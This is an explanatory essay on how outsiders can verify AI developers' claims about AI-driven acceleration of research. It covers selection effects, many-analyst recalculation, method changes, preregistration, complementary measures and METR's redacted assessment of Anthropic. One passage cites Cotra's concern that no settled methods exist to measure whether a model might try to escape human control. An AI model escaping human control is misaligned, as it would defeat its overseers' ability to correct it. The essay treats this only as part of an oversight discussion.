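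A gap can also appear without manipulation. Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management? The Shapes of the Frequency Distributions of Earnings Metrics Are Not Evidence Ipso Facto*, argued that researchers' methods had partly created the well-known gap just below zero earnings. To compare large and small firms, researchers divided profit by the firm's market value or share price. Investors price a firm with a small loss lower than one with a small profit, so the division moves small losses further from zero and leaves fewer firms just below it. Researchers also dropped firms with missing data, and those firms were not a random selection.

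Speedup figures have their own selection problem. A developer near a threshold has to estimate its pace carefully, but once it has declared the threshold met, it has much less need to publish a number. Anthropic based its November declaration on expected models and gave no new figure. Reports of speedups above 2 could therefore be scarce even if no developer understated its figure.

### Running every reasonable calculation

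With so few reports, outsiders can learn more by recalculating a single figure in many ways. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration of how much the choice of analysis can matter. Twenty-nine teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior expectations explained much of the spread.

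So honest analysts can disagree widely, and one low figure within a wide range is no evidence of slanting. Outsiders can learn more by checking where a developer's figure falls among all the reasonable ones. The invented company's 1.4 is lower than 29 of its 36 possible results. If the company revised its method for every report and its figure always fell that low in the range, coincidence would become an unlikely explanation.

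But someone has to decide which calculations are reasonable, and that choice is open to the same abuse. The company could add a baseline of 22 points a year to the list and turn "four results out of 36 reach 2" into "four out of 48" without measuring anything new. Counting results also gives every calculation equal weight, but one that leaves out the models most likely to be speeding up research deserves less, however many variations of it there are.

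In principle, analysts can use the data to choose among the methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for the whole field in April. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability, from a straight line to one that grows ever steeper, and checked how well each predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. But this approach works only if some methods predict better than others. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR had to rely on judgement and other evidence, and its team did not all agree that the pace had roughly doubled.

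Unlike METR, people without Anthropic's data can't try the alternatives, and they may not even know what the index contains. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a failed attempt to get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. The best guess was that Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. An outsider who has to guess at the mix of tests can't recalculate the index with a different mix.

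### Changed methods and one-sided corrections

A change of method is easier to investigate, because the developer can apply the old method to the new data. Suppose the invented company reported 1.9 last year with the large token budget and reports 1.8 this year with the usual one. With the large budget, this year's figure would be 2.1. The reported fall of 0.1 therefore combines a real rise of 0.2 with a drop of 0.3 caused by the change in method. A developer that published this comparison with every revision would lose most of the benefit of switching to a convenient method, though it would have to run some tests twice.

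Over several years, the comparisons would also show whether the revisions tend to move the figure in one direction. If each revision were equally likely to raise or lower the figure, six in a row would all lower it by chance about once in 64 times. But some revisions have an expected direction. Replacing saturated tests, for example, should usually raise the measured pace. If a developer had replaced its saturated tests three times and the figure had never risen, it would need to explain why, even though three revisions prove little by themselves.

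The same check applies to mistakes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* omits two objections to the staff survey because METR expected Anthropic to correct the errors behind them. Both errors made the survey look more reassuring, but two random errors would both do that a quarter of the time. Anthropic's rewordings of its threshold don't form a pattern either, since the April version may have made the threshold easier to reach and the July version could only make it harder. Outsiders would need a much longer public record of changes, with each change's effect on the figure, to detect a consistent bias in one direction.

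### Settling the method beforehand

If the invented company had written down its tests, models, budget and baseline before the year began, it would have had one figure to report instead of 36. Tests saturate, so it could not have frozen everything, but it could have fixed the rule for replacing them. For example, it could have committed to replacing a test once three models had scored above 95 percent on it, and to running at least four older models on the replacement.

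Fixing the method early works best against choices whose effect depends on the results. In January, for example, nobody at the company would know whether public or internal models were going to improve faster. Fixing the method works less well when the company already knows which way a choice will push the result. The fastest earlier period is never slower than the average, so using it as the baseline lowers the acceleration factor whatever happens, and a company could commit to it years ahead for that reason.

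Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra is writing about loss of control, which is much harder to measure than speed. But an auditor asked to check whether AI had "doubled our pace of progress" would also have to decide first what the phrase meant, and that decision could affect the result more than all the errors the audit found.

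### Publishing several measures

A developer has less to gain from a convenient figure if it also publishes others that could contradict it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures for this purpose, although several concern how well people can oversee automated research and not how fast it goes. Five of them bear closely on acceleration:

| Measure | What the developer would report | How it could mislead |
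|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in computing power needed for a given score | Better data or larger training runs can also cause the fall |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, which software would log | The hours also change when the company's priorities do |
| Headcount | The number and seniority of researchers on each team | AI can make researchers more valuable, so the number may rise until automation is nearly complete |
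| Use of computing power | How much goes to each research activity, including running AI agents | Someone has to classify each job |
| High-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped choices such as launching a training run | Researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures in combination because none of them tracks automation perfectly. Suppose the invented company reported an acceleration factor of 1.2. If its researchers had also stopped writing code by hand, and AI agents were using three times as much of its computing power as a year earlier, readers would have good reason to ask how it calculated the 1.2. The company could understate the other measures too, but it would have to do so consistently across all of them, and some come from records that other departments keep.

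Compute efficiency is the closest of the five to a direct measure of research progress, but it can vary a great deal with the size of the models compared. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one that used 30 times the computing power. A developer that could pick the size of the training runs after seeing the results could choose from a fourfold range of efficiency gains.

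The 14 also include staff surveys, and Chan and colleagues describe two ways the answers can be too low. People who get used to AI tools raise their standard for what counts as a meaningful gain. And once AI has taken over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job, so their answers leave out the largest savings. Neither effect appears in the 2025 trial that analysts usually cite when they discount such surveys.

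Developers will regard some of these numbers as too sensitive to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, possibly releasing only totals for the industry. Totals protect companies well, but they can hide whether any one developer has crossed a threshold. If three developers had acceleration factors of 1.1, 1.3 and 2.1, the average of 1.5 would conceal the one high enough to matter. A regulator would need to see each developer's figures, even if the public did not.

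### Assessors with access, and what they can publish

An outside assessor who works inside the company can rerun the index with other tests, ask why a baseline changed and see undisclosed models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access", and that the company had signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic expects evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

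METR largely fits that description. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations but uses free tokens from AI companies for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An evaluator that relied heavily on a company's models for its daily work would have some reason to stay on good terms with that company, though a much weaker one than if the company paid it a fee. METR's findings about Anthropic in November show no sign of such influence.

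METR's access to the evidence does not solve the problem for other outsiders. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they cannot test whether a different reading of it would have changed the conclusions, which is the most important check when the evidence allows several readings.

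Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its private case is stronger than the one it was allowed to make publicly, which is built around the index. If so, outsiders can criticise only the weaker case. Showing that the index is compatible with a factor of 1.1 would not refute a conclusion that rests mainly on the private case.

A review can be hard to check even without redactions, as METR's review of the February risk report was. Anthropic's case in that report relied on internal test suites, internal monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey, none of which readers could examine.

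Anthropic's reason for the November redactions was that the details could help rivals speed up. That is a serious concern given fears that the whole field is already moving too fast, and it applies well to training methods but less well to summary numbers. For example, METR might have been able to publish how fast the computing power for experiments had grown relative to the old trend without saying how many chips Anthropic owned. Even a ratio can tell a competitor something, but it would have let readers work out for themselves how much of the acceleration to credit to chips.

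On November 18, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of legal powers to gain access to models among the gaps in Britain's rules. Nine days later the committee asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the redacted material was too commercially sensitive to share. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White added, calling this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

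The committee's chair replied the same day (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. Confidential disclosure would meet Anthropic's stated concern about rivals, provided the committee could keep the document secret. Members of Parliament could not recalculate the index, but with a technical adviser they could find out whether the withheld evidence was consistent with the published figures.
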